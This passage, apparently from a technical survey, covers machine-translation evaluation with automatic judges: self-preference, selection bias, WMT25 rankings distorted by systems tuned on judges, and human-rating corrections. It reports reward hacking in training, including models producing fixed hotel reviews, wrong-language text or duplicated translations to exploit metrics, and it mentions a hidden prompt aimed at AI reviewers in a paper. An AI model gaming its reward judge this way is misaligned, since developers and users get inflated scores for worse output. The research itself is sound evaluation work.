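Even with only one translation, and so nothing to choose between, the routing judge gave 2.84 extra points. Self-preference could explain this, but so could strictness, since GPT-4o-mini may mark more errors in any model's translations. The experiment included no translations by another model family. If the routing judge also gave such translations 2.84 extra points, strictness would be the better explanation.

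In the best-of-five version, the gap grew by almost four points. The routing judge's average rose from 88.11 to 92.37, while the reporting judge's rose by only 0.31. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't widen the gap, but selection should if the two judges hardly agree on which translation of a verse is better, because picking the highest of five scores favors translations that the routing judge scored too high. The generator also sampled more randomly in this version than in the others, which could have affected the gap too.

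Selection doesn't explain every difference. Without the revision loop, a step that fills in subjects and verbs that the Sanskrit omits raised the gap from 1.94 to 4.49 points. The routing judge might have chosen between drafts at this step too, or the judge may favor text that a Gemma model has edited, which would be real self-preference.

The reporting judge is also unreliable. Its stated scores differed by an average of 16.37 points from the scores calculated from its own error lists, so the team used the lists. When three worked examples were added to its prompt, its new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.47. Its average scores for all 12 versions fell between 85.2 and 86.0, so it may miss improvements that the routing judge detects. Without human ratings, the 0.31-point gain can't establish how much choosing among five translations helped.

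Keeping the two judges separate was still worthwhile. The full system improved on a single translation by 3.22 points according to the routing judge, but by only 0.63 according to the reporting judge. The smaller figure is safer to publish. chrF++ against human references also rose, from 29.27 to 30.33.

### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST for when a developer knows which metric chose the outputs. It estimates the score the metric would have given if it had not been used to choose them. When that metric is COMET-22, a statistical model first learns to predict its scores from those of several other metrics, using translations that COMET-22 didn't help to choose. The model then predicts a score for each translation that COMET-22 did choose, and this prediction replaces the actual score. If translations with similar chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and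 MetricX scores usually get 85 from COMET-22, a chosen translation with a score of 88 would be marked down to about 85.

They tested MINTADJUST on WMT's 2024 human ratings, using every pair of systems that included Tower, which chooses its outputs by COMET score. Soft pairwise accuracy was 0.8278 with the correction and 0.8277 with uncorrected COMET-22. When Tower was compared only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correction raised accuracy from 0.6775 to 0.6846. That comparison covers just 32 pairs of systems, so the improvement could easily be chance.

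Switching metrics didn't help either. MetricX scored 0.8219 on the full set, slightly below COMET-22, and chrF scored 0.5958. Since chrF has little in common with COMET-22, it should be less affected by the selection, but it was much worse at judging these translations.

Some versions of MINTADJUST did better. The best one used only metrics with references, learned from all the other systems' translations, and reached 0.8656. A version that used only QE judges, the only option for someone without references, reached 0.8199, slightly less than uncorrected COMET-22. A developer would also need human ratings to find out which version works best on their own systems.

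The correction can't remove an error that all its input metrics share. If COMET-22 picks a fluent mistranslation that the other metrics also score highly, the predicted score will be high too. The correction can also remove real improvements. If COMET-22 is the only metric that gives a good idiom a higher score, MINTADJUST will treat the difference as inflation. Human ratings could reveal both mistakes, which the other metrics' scores can't show.

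### When competition systems tune to the judges

The same problem affects public rankings. Many teams in WMT's 2025 translation competition used automatic judges to filter data, train their models or choose outputs. To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues left out systems that had probably been tuned on a judge's scores. The table shows how this changed each judge's agreement with the human ranking.

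| Judge | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| SENTINEL-CAND | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22 and MetricX-25-QE, which belong to families that developers often tune on, improved clearly. GPT-4.1 and chrF barely changed, so the smaller set of systems wasn't simply easier to rank. The gap between COMET-22 and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.140 to 0.070, which suggests that tuning explains much, but not all, of COMET-22's poor result.

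Tuning doesn't explain some other changes as well. SENTINEL-CAND improved more than either of the trained judges, although it scores text without the source and few developers would tune a system on it. It learned from WMT ratings, as COMET-22 did, so it may give higher scores to the same surface features that tuned systems acquire. Command R7B got much worse, perhaps because the remaining systems were closer in quality, or because their mistakes are harder for a small model to judge. Changing the set of systems can shift a judge's result by nearly a tenth even when tuning isn't an obvious cause.

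### The automatic ranking and the human one

WMT published an automatic ranking in 2025 before it had the human results. Its organisers combined five judges: GPT-4.1 and Command A, both given an ESA-style prompt, and the trained judges MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. They hoped that the judges' different weaknesses would balance out. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledges that scores from trained judges often correlate strongly with each other, and that some teams might have tuned their systems on the prompted judges too.

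Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first by the five judges' scores in every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro won on human ratings. It was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, while Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for first only in English–Italian and English–Korean. The rankings probably differ because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it on rewards from xCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the judges, and from DeepSeek V3 with a similar prompt. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, and it won in 10 language pairs among small open systems.

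The scores for English–Czech show which judges went wrong. Laniqo, another entry, used both MBR decoding and QE to choose its translations.

| System | xCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 0.630 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
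| DeepSeek V3 | 0.565 | 0.628 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET-XL score of any system, but people scored it 22.6 points below Gemini. GPT-4.1's scores reflected this gap, but averaging the five judges' scores hid it. The combined ranking placed Laniqo level with Command A and Claude 4, which people scored 10 and 13 points higher than Laniqo.

GPT-4.1 scored its own translations above DeepSeek V3's, contrary to the human result. This may be self-preference, but Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations above every other system's, so the two judges may favor qualities that the human rater didn't. WMT lists only one annotator for this language pair, so the difference could also reflect that person's preference.

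Choosing by a judge's score doesn't always lead to results like Laniqo's. Algharb also used MBR decoding and QE, and human evaluators ranked it first for English–Chinese, although the automatic ranking had put it behind Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini.

Command A allows a more direct comparison because two versions of it were entered. The organisers ran the ordinary model, and the second entry, CommandA-WMT, used a version its developers had tuned for translation and combined with MBR decoding. A lower automatic rank is better.

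| Language pair | Automatic rank, ordinary | Automatic rank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The tuned version had a better automatic rank than the ordinary version in all five language pairs. Its human scores were also higher in three pairs, but they were slightly lower in German and less than half the ordinary version's in Egyptian Arabic. The two versions differ in training as well as in how they choose outputs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of MBR decoding.

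The Arabic result probably reflects systems translating into Modern Standard Arabic instead of the requested Egyptian. The four systems ranked highest by automatic scoring, including Shy-hunyuan-MT, all received human scores below 4, while GPT-4.1 ranked tenth by automatic scoring and received a human score of 77.0. CometKiwi-XL, which doesn't account for the requested variety, scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above GPT-4.1. If a generator writes some candidates in each variety and a judge like this one scores Standard Arabic higher, choosing by its score will make the final output more likely to be in the wrong variety.

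Egyptian readers generally understand Standard Arabic, so a human score of 3.2 means that the system didn't follow the request, not that its text was unreadable. The prompts for GPT-4.1 and Command A did name the requested language. As a judge, GPT-4.1 ranked the best Egyptian translations above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100.

These errors also affected which systems people rated, because WMT could include only about 18 per language pair in the human evaluation and gave priority to small open systems. The automatic ranking put IRB-MT, one of those small systems, 22nd for Egyptian Arabic, but human raters placed it seventh. Gemma 3 27B had almost the same automatic score but received no human ratings, so its automatic rank became its official result.

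For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submitted system, apart from obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic results. To make this affordable, the organisers would choose which translations to rate during the evaluation. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that they would no longer use automatic metrics to reduce the number of systems. The organisers didn't give a reason, but the 2025 results provide a good one, because human ratings can't show whether an automatic judge was wrong to exclude a system that people never rated.

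## Training a model on the judge's score

Instead of using the judge's scores to choose among candidates, a developer can train the generator on them, so that it writes high-scoring translations on the first attempt. Shy-hunyuan-MT received this kind of training, and it came first in WMT's 2025 automatic ranking but not in the human one. The method is most attractive for languages with few professional translations, because training with a QE judge requires only source text, which is much easier to find.

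### How one error spreads

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a simple version of the training loop:

1. The generator writes several translations of each source passage in a batch.
2. The judge scores them.
3. The generator trains on the highest-scoring translation of each passage.
4. The updated generator translates the next batch.

Suppose the generator adds an invented sentence to one translation in 1,000, and the judge always scores such a translation highest. With eight candidates per passage, the chance that at least one contains an invention is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8 percent. If the developer only reranks, 0.8 percent of the final translations will have the fault, and the rate will stay there because the generator doesn't change. RAFT trains the generator on the selected translations, including the faulty ones. If the generator learns to match them exactly, its error rate rises to 0.8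 percent after the first round, and to 6, 40 and 98 percent after the next three. Four rounds with eight candidates have the same effect as reranking 8⁴, or 4,096, candidates once.

In real training, a model copies its examples less exactly, so the fault would spread more slowly, but it could still be easy to miss at first. A developer who read 50 translations after the first round would probably find no inventions, but three rounds later nearly every translation would have one.

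Many recent systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which learns from all the candidates instead of only the best. Each translation gets

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a judge's slight mistake into a strong signal. If seven translations score 80 and one with an invented sentence scores 82, the faulty one has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 100.

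### Early failures

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English–German model to raise its BLEURT score. Each training step shifted probability toward the higher-scoring of 12 candidate translations. BLEURT rose by 15 percent while BLEU fell to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two almost identical German hotel reviews praising the location and the staff. BLEURT scored this review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

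BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, so having a reference doesn't by itself prevent this kind of failure. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data and suggest that BLEURT scores such reviews well because of the same corpus. If so, the model and BLEURT share a blind spot, since the same data made the review easy to produce and raised its score.

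They also trained a German–English model on BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities. That model's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Like UvA-MT, BARTScore probably gives repetitive text high scores because such text is easy to predict.

The model stopped producing hotel reviews when it was trained on BLEURT together with a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore (which compares representations of individual words). Yan and colleagues checked the improvement only with automatic metrics, and they warn that their method can't reveal a fault that all the metrics share.

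He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, found similar failures with quality estimation (QE) judges. They used RAFT to train LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, for 10 rounds and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model, for 20. Each round used 1,024 source sentences with eight candidate translations each. They compared the judge's score with BLEURT on development data.

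With their main judge, the judge's score rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings. In two of these, BLEURT improved before declining, and in the third it declined from the start. Translations in the wrong language or of the wrong length were uncommon early in training but could become much more common near the end, much as in the calculation above.

In one Chinese-to-English example, the judge scored a correct translation below two wrong ones. It gave 2.84 to the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", 5.60 to a version that added five invented tips for responsible drinking, and 4.58 to a translation into German.

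Their repair, RAFT+, discards any candidate that is in the wrong language or far too long or short for its source. The table shows NLLB's average results for translation between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech:

| Training | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before RAFT | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| RAFT | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| RAFT+ | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET-22 scores improved under plain RAFT even though many translations were in the wrong language. COMET-22 is related to the QE judge that supplied the training score, so this is another case of metric interference.

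Professional translators compared LLaMA's translations from before and after RAFT+ and rated the new ones better or equal in 92.5 percent of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3 percent for Chinese–English. Many of those ratings may have been ties, since the BLEURT score for English–Chinese rose by less than a point with either of the two main judges. The study had no human ratings for Ukrainian or Czech, where plain RAFT had done the most damage. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their checks also can't detect invented text that leaves a translation at an ordinary length.

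### WALAR's extra checks

Newer judges have similar weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and MetricX-24 to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that translates about 100 languages. The training data was news text in 22 languages, without translations. When MetricX-24's score was the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8 to 92 percent.

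A much smaller Qwen model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 takes a source, a translation and optionally a reference, all joined into one text, so the second copy looked like a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The small model did this in every case, but the larger models did not.

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks. A language detector gives any translation in the wrong language −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Other translations get

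MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

The alignment score comes from a separate multilingual model, which matches words in the source to words with similar meanings in the translation. The score is an F1 that combines the share of the translation's words that have a match with the share of the source's words that have one. Invented text lowers the first share and omissions lower the second. Copied source words would match perfectly, so another program first removes passages left in the wrong language.

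The table shows what each check contributes. The last two columns are averages for translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU adapted to many languages, and xCOMET scores any translation in the wrong language as zero.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
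| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The references averaged 62 tokens. With only the language check, the model still padded its translations, and its spBLEU was lower than before training. But this version had the highest xCOMET score, so a developer who looked only at xCOMET would have chosen it over WALAR.

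Across 1,414 translation directions, training with WALAR raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, which judged with references, rose from 57 to 67. Human raters also preferred the trained model's translations in the two directions they tested. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation 42 percent of the time and the original's 24 percent. For English–Kannada, they preferred the trained model's 51 percent of the time and the original's 10 percent. The method helped two other base models less, with spBLEU gains of 0.5 and 1.0.

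Although WALAR trains on source text alone, its developers needed references to tune it. They chose a weight of 20 for the alignment score because it gave the best spBLEU on validation data. xCOMET was highest with a weight of 5, and MetricX was highest with no alignment score. A team without references would have had little reason to weight alignment so heavily.

Much of the gain may also be possible without repeated training. Liu and colleagues generated 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the best WALAR score, and fine-tuned the model once on the translations they kept. This gave about 70 percent of WALAR's gain in spBLEU but only about a third of its gain in xCOMET. An error that the score doesn't penalize also has less opportunity to spread in a single round.

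*Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a model that reasons before it translates. The model learned to exploit its reward for similar meaning by writing vague paraphrases or copying source words. Its developers then rewarded a combination of BLEU and COMET, and both scores improved together. This is only weak evidence of better translation because both metrics were part of the reward.

### Updating the judge with RIVAL

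WALAR's checks cover faults its developers had already noticed. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the judge as the generator changes.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. A 72-billion-parameter judge, trained to tell GPT-4o's translations from Qwen2.5-7B's, was right 99.5 percent of the time. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on this judge's score, the score kept improving. But when GPT-4o graded the translations, the gap between its own and Qwen2.5-7B's narrowed and then widened again. Qwen2.5-7B had started adding translations of lines that weren't in the source.

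Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge's training data, in which every weak translation came from the original Qwen model. As training changed Qwen's translations, the judge had to score text unlike any it had been trained on, which is a case of extremal Goodhart.

RIVAL therefore alternates between training the generator and training the judge. After each round, the current generator translates the source texts again, and the judge learns to distinguish these new translations from GPT-4o's. If the generator has started inventing lines, the weak translations now include examples, so the judge can learn to penalize this. The judge also keeps training on some older outputs. Each update can reuse the same source texts and GPT-4o translations.

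| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-4o (1 to 4) | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.5 |

In the third round, accuracy fell while COMETKiwi still rose, so updating the judge had not fully solved the problem. Li and colleagues then gave the judge a second task, predicting a translation's BLEU score against the strong translation. On WMT's English–Chinese data, COMETKiwi rose with or without this task, but between the first and third rounds BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with it and fell from 33.3 to 30.1 without it. English–German translation, which the training didn't cover, got worse on both metrics, though ordinary fine-tuning harmed it more.

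Human evidence for RIVAL is indirect. Three volunteers rated subtitle translations, and their average scores were close to GPT-4o's, which supports using GPT-4o as the evaluator. But GPT-4o also wrote the translations that RIVAL trained the small model to match, and these served as references during grading. GPT-4o gave its own translations an average of 4.00 out of 4. Some of RIVAL's measured gain could therefore come from the small model sounding more like GPT-4o. For the WMT data, the only evidence is BLEU and COMETKiwi scores.

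### Direct Quality Optimization

Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) provide more direct human evidence in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*. They started with a 500-million-parameter NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages, and used COMETKiwi as the judge.

In each round, the model translated 8,000 English passages into one of five languages: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. It wrote 65 candidates per passage. The highest-scoring candidate became the "winner", and a random candidate that scored at least 0.005 lower became the "loser". Training then increased

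margin = log[p(winner) / p₀(winner)] − log[p(loser) / p₀(loser)]

where p is the probability under the current model and p₀ the probability under the original one. The loss is −log σ(0.5 × margin), where σ is the logistic function. Its pull weakens as the margin grows, and at a margin of 4 it is about a quarter as strong as at zero. Since p₀ comes from the original model in every round, a preference that the model has already learned strongly gets little further reinforcement. Uhlig and colleagues ran five rounds and generated new candidates for each.

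Scores on COMETKiwi, COMET-22 and BLEURT improved in all 30 languages, and BLEU scores improved in every language except Hindi. The researchers ran the human test on Japanese and Lithuanian, which they had not used in this training and which are not closely related to any language they had used. Professional translators marked errors in 100 passages per language using MQM. The average deduction fell from 6.3 to 5.2 points for Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 for Lithuanian, and both improvements were statistically significant.

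Some improvements involved rules that the model could not have learned from the training languages. Latvian adapts the spelling of foreign names, so George Clooney becomes Džordžs Klūnijs. The original model did this only occasionally, while the trained model did it almost every time. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the rule from good translations in its original data, but had also learned from bad ones to ignore it. Training on COMETKiwi's preferences then made the patterns found in good translations more likely across languages.

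COMETKiwi's task was also fairly easy. In Japanese, the generator's original translations averaged more than one major error per passage, so the judge could help improve them a lot without being able to rank excellent translations. A stronger generator would probably gain less from the same judge. Uhlig and colleagues stopped after five rounds, so it isn't known whether a longer run would have failed.

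### When the model is its own judge

All the judges discussed so far learned from human ratings or from a stronger model's translations. A fully closed loop has no such source, because the generator also judges its own outputs.

In self-refinement, a model criticizes and rewrites its output without further training. The Sanskrit experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggests how this can amplify self-preference. After general self-revision, the Gemma models' translations scored an average of 2.93 points higher than single translations with the Gemma judge, but only 0.12 points higher with GPT-4o-mini. Revision may have brought the text closer to Gemma's preferred style without improving it much, though GPT-4o-mini may have missed real improvements.

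Self-rewarding training makes such changes permanent. A model writes several answers, grades them and is trained on the ones it scores highest. As with reranking, the danger is that it ranks the answers wrongly. A self-preference bonus that is equal for all of them doesn't affect the ranking. If the model treats "educato" as meaning "educated", it will mark down the occasional answer that correctly says "polite", and training will make that translation rarer still.

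The best evidence on long runs comes from mathematics and science questions, where researchers can compare the reward with the right answer. The usual method is majority voting, in which the model answers a question perhaps 16 times and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. If the model answers "12" seven times, "15" five times and something else four times, training makes "12" more likely, even if "15" is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

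If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, a model that initially favored the right answer on 60 percent of questions would end up with 60 percent accuracy. In practice, long training can do much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked and then collapsed, just as the model's self-assigned reward jumped.

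*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse. By step 846 of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It got full reward because all its attempts agreed, so 0, like the hotel review, scored well whatever the input.

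Agreement can also rise without an obvious collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, once with the true answers and once with majority votes. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but this didn't improve accuracy.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares majority voting with rewards based on the model's own confidence. Performance rose and then fell with every method tested. The paper concludes that all these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps when its confidence is a good guide to correctness and fails badly when it isn't. How long training ran before performance collapsed depended mainly on what the model knew at the start. The paper proposes using that time as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training with true answers.

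They also tested a form of self-verification, in which the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from confidence or agreement. Performance kept improving without the same collapse, although they call the evidence preliminary. The method relies on the generation-verification gap, so it is less likely to help with translation errors that come from misreading the source.

### What separates steady gains from collapse

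Training on majority votes works for a while even though the votes are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at all the questions in a batch together, since the questions share one set of model parameters. They found that a question's own answers account for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch account for nearly all the rest.

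How much damage wrong votes do then depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction. If they push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal eventually grows in proportion to the number itself. Going from 256 questions to 1,024 would make the signal about four times as strong but the error only twice as strong. In one batch, 76 of 256 questions had a wrong majority, but the update still raised the model's expected accuracy on 82 percent of them.

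To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives the estimated cosine between each update and the update from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that training pushes the model away from correct answers. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

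| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Two judges can therefore be wrong equally often while one is useful for training and the other ruins the model. Wilson and colleagues didn't test translation, but the same reasoning explains the translation failures well. A judge that doesn't notice when a translation is in the wrong language repeats that mistake across passages, so larger batches don't help. A judge whose errors are random could correlate less with human ratings and still be safer to train on. This is a good reason to fix a judge's systematic faults before trying to improve its overall agreement with people.

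These findings apply to short runs. After 20 training steps with majority rewards, the most common of 64 answers was right on 77 percent of a set of mathematics problems, up from 75 percent. With correct rewards, it was right on 85 percent. The errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Over hundreds of steps, a small shared error could grow large enough to cause the collapses described above.

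How much a model gains also depends on its starting ability. In the RAFT+ experiments, larger models gained more, and a 600-million-parameter model without general pretraining did not benefit. Training a model on its own outputs can make good translations more likely only if it already writes some.

Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes from the original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current one, but gave a much less useful update. Fresh judgments therefore help, but they aren't enough, because majority voting produces them at every step and still collapses in long runs. Unlike these votes, RIVAL's updates compare the generator's latest outputs with translations from a stronger model.

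*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several safeguards for closed loops. In one, a slowly updated copy of the model provides the judgments, so the target changes more slowly than the generator. Another is meant to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority takes over. The survey notes that the reward in these methods still comes from the model's own answers.

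Stopping training in time is hard because the judge's score can keep rising after quality starts to fall. He and colleagues chose their best RAFT models by BLEURT score on development data, which required references. Waiting for an obvious collapse can make recovery harder. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested majority-vote training on 64 multiple-choice questions while varying an exploration setting that encourages varied answers. In two runs, a collapsed model recovered only when the setting was about 0.2 above the level at which it had collapsed.

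## What outside evidence is needed, and how much

The repairs described so far rely on evidence from outside the generator and its judge. WALAR's developers needed a language detector and references, and finding the best version of MINTADJUST took human ratings. These external anchors catch different errors:

| Anchor | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of a random sample | The judge's average bias, and any fault that raters notice | Rare faults outside the sample, and faults that raters overlook |
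| Professional references | Wrong, missing or added meaning | Errors in the reference itself |
| References made from machine output | Mistakes that the models behind the reference did not make | Misreadings that those models share with the judge |
| Rule checks | Wrong language, script, length or formatting | A wrong meaning in the right form |
| Formal checks | Any invalid step in a proof | A valid proof of a different claim |

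Human ratings are the most general outside evidence because they show how far a judge's scores are off on average, and which systems the errors favor. A professional reference is more useful for single passages, where Lavie and colleagues found in 2025 that reference-based baselines beat language models. A reference made from machine output helps only where the models that produced it got the meaning of the source right. If they all translate "educato" (Italian for "polite") as "educated", the reference will make the mistake look correct.

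A rule check, such as a test for the right alphabet, doesn't interpret the text, so it can neither share the judge's misreadings nor correct them. It also catches only faults that someone has thought of. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same color as the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it because he was looking for such prompts. A human reviewer would probably have missed the instruction, and a language model might have followed it.

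### Combining a judge with a sample of human ratings

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better system A translates than system B. Human ratings of 200 passages give an unbiased but imprecise answer. A model judge can score thousands of passages but may favor one system. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) combine the human ratings with the judge's scores in a method they call prediction-powered evaluation.

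The judge scores both systems' translations of every passage, and people rate both translations for a random sample of the passages. This gives three averages:

- H, A's lead over B according to people, on the rated passages
- J(rated), A's lead according to the judge, on the same passages
- J(unrated), A's lead according to the judge, on all the other passages

The estimate of A's true lead is

H + λ × [J(unrated) − J(rated)]

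where λ sets how much the judge's scores count. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings. If λ is 1, it equals the judge's lead on the unrated passages minus the judge's average error on the rated ones.

Suppose the judge puts A ahead by 4.0 points on the unrated passages and 3.8 on the rated ones, while people put A ahead by 1.0 on the rated ones. The judge overstates A's lead by 2.8 points on the rated passages, so with λ at 1 the estimate is 4.0 − 2.8, or 1.2. If the judge and A are the same model, this correction removes its average self-preference, and the developer doesn't need to know what caused it.

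The method works because the rated passages are a random sample. J(rated) and J(unrated) therefore have the same expected value, however biased the judge is, so their difference is zero on average and adds no bias to the estimate. In any one sample, the difference adjusts for how the rated passages happen to differ from the rest. Here the judge gave A a slightly smaller lead on the rated passages than on the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to favor B, so the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

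To see how many ratings this saves, let L be the number of rated passages and U the number of unrated ones. Let V(H) and V(J) be the variances of the human and judge leads from passage to passage, and C their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

V(H)/L + λ² × V(J) × (1/L + 1/U) − 2λ × C/L

The first term is the variance from human ratings alone. The second is noise that the judge adds, and the third is noise that it removes. The total is smallest when λ = C / [V(J) × (1 + L/U)]. Putting this value back in gives

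V(H)/L × [1 − r² × U/(L + U)]

where r is the correlation between the human and judge leads. If there are far more unrated passages than rated ones, the last fraction is close to 1 and the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − r². The share of ratings saved is therefore about r². With a correlation of 0.6, r² is 0.36, and 128 ratings do the work of 200. The saving is smaller if unrated passages are scarce:

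| Correlation | Ratings that match 200, many unrated passages | With only 200 unrated passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 182 | 191 |
| 0.6 | 128 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 87 |

This correlation is across single passages, so the judge that ranks systems best doesn't necessarily save the most ratings. Gao and colleagues measure how useful a judge is for saving ratings by averaging r² over all pairs of systems. The resulting order of judges looked more like a segment-level ranking than a system-level one. A prompted model that gives many translations the same round score may therefore be a poor choice, even if its average scores rank the systems correctly.

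A judge that is consistently wrong can also reduce the number of ratings needed, because the formula squares the correlation. If the judge's lead tends to fall when the human lead rises, λ becomes negative and the scores are still informative.

When two systems are close, comparing them takes many human ratings, even with a good judge. Suppose one system's lead in human ratings varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 ratings, the 95 percent confidence interval is 2.8 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 1 point takes about 1,540 ratings, or about 980 with a judge whose estimate of the lead on each passage correlates with the human one at 0.6.

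### How well the correction worked on WMT data

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with more than 1,000 source texts and human scores for 11 to 17 systems. For each pair of systems, they treated the average difference in human scores over the full dataset as the true difference. They then drew between 20 and 200 texts at random with their human scores, and another 800 with the human scores hidden. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

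A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the truth in 95 percent of such trials. Intervals from GEMBA alone, an earlier version of the prompted judge GEMBA-v2, contained it only about 30 percent of the time. GEMBA had scored so many texts that the intervals were very narrow, but they were often centered on the wrong value. Scoring more texts would have narrowed them further without moving them closer to the truth.

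Corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. The choice of judge affected only how much narrower they were. Both MetricX and BLEU narrowed the intervals, MetricX by much more.

A developer needs fewer ratings to compare two systems if both are rated on the same passages. Some passages are hard for every system, and using the same ones cancels out much of that difficulty. Gao and colleagues estimate that using different passages for each system would raise the variance of the corrected estimate by 11 to 167 percent on average, depending on the dataset. At the upper end, a developer would need more than twice as many ratings for the same precision.

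### When the correction stops being valid

The guarantee holds only if people rate a random sample of passages. If they rate only passages that the judge scored low, the judge's average error on those may be quite different from its average error on the rest.

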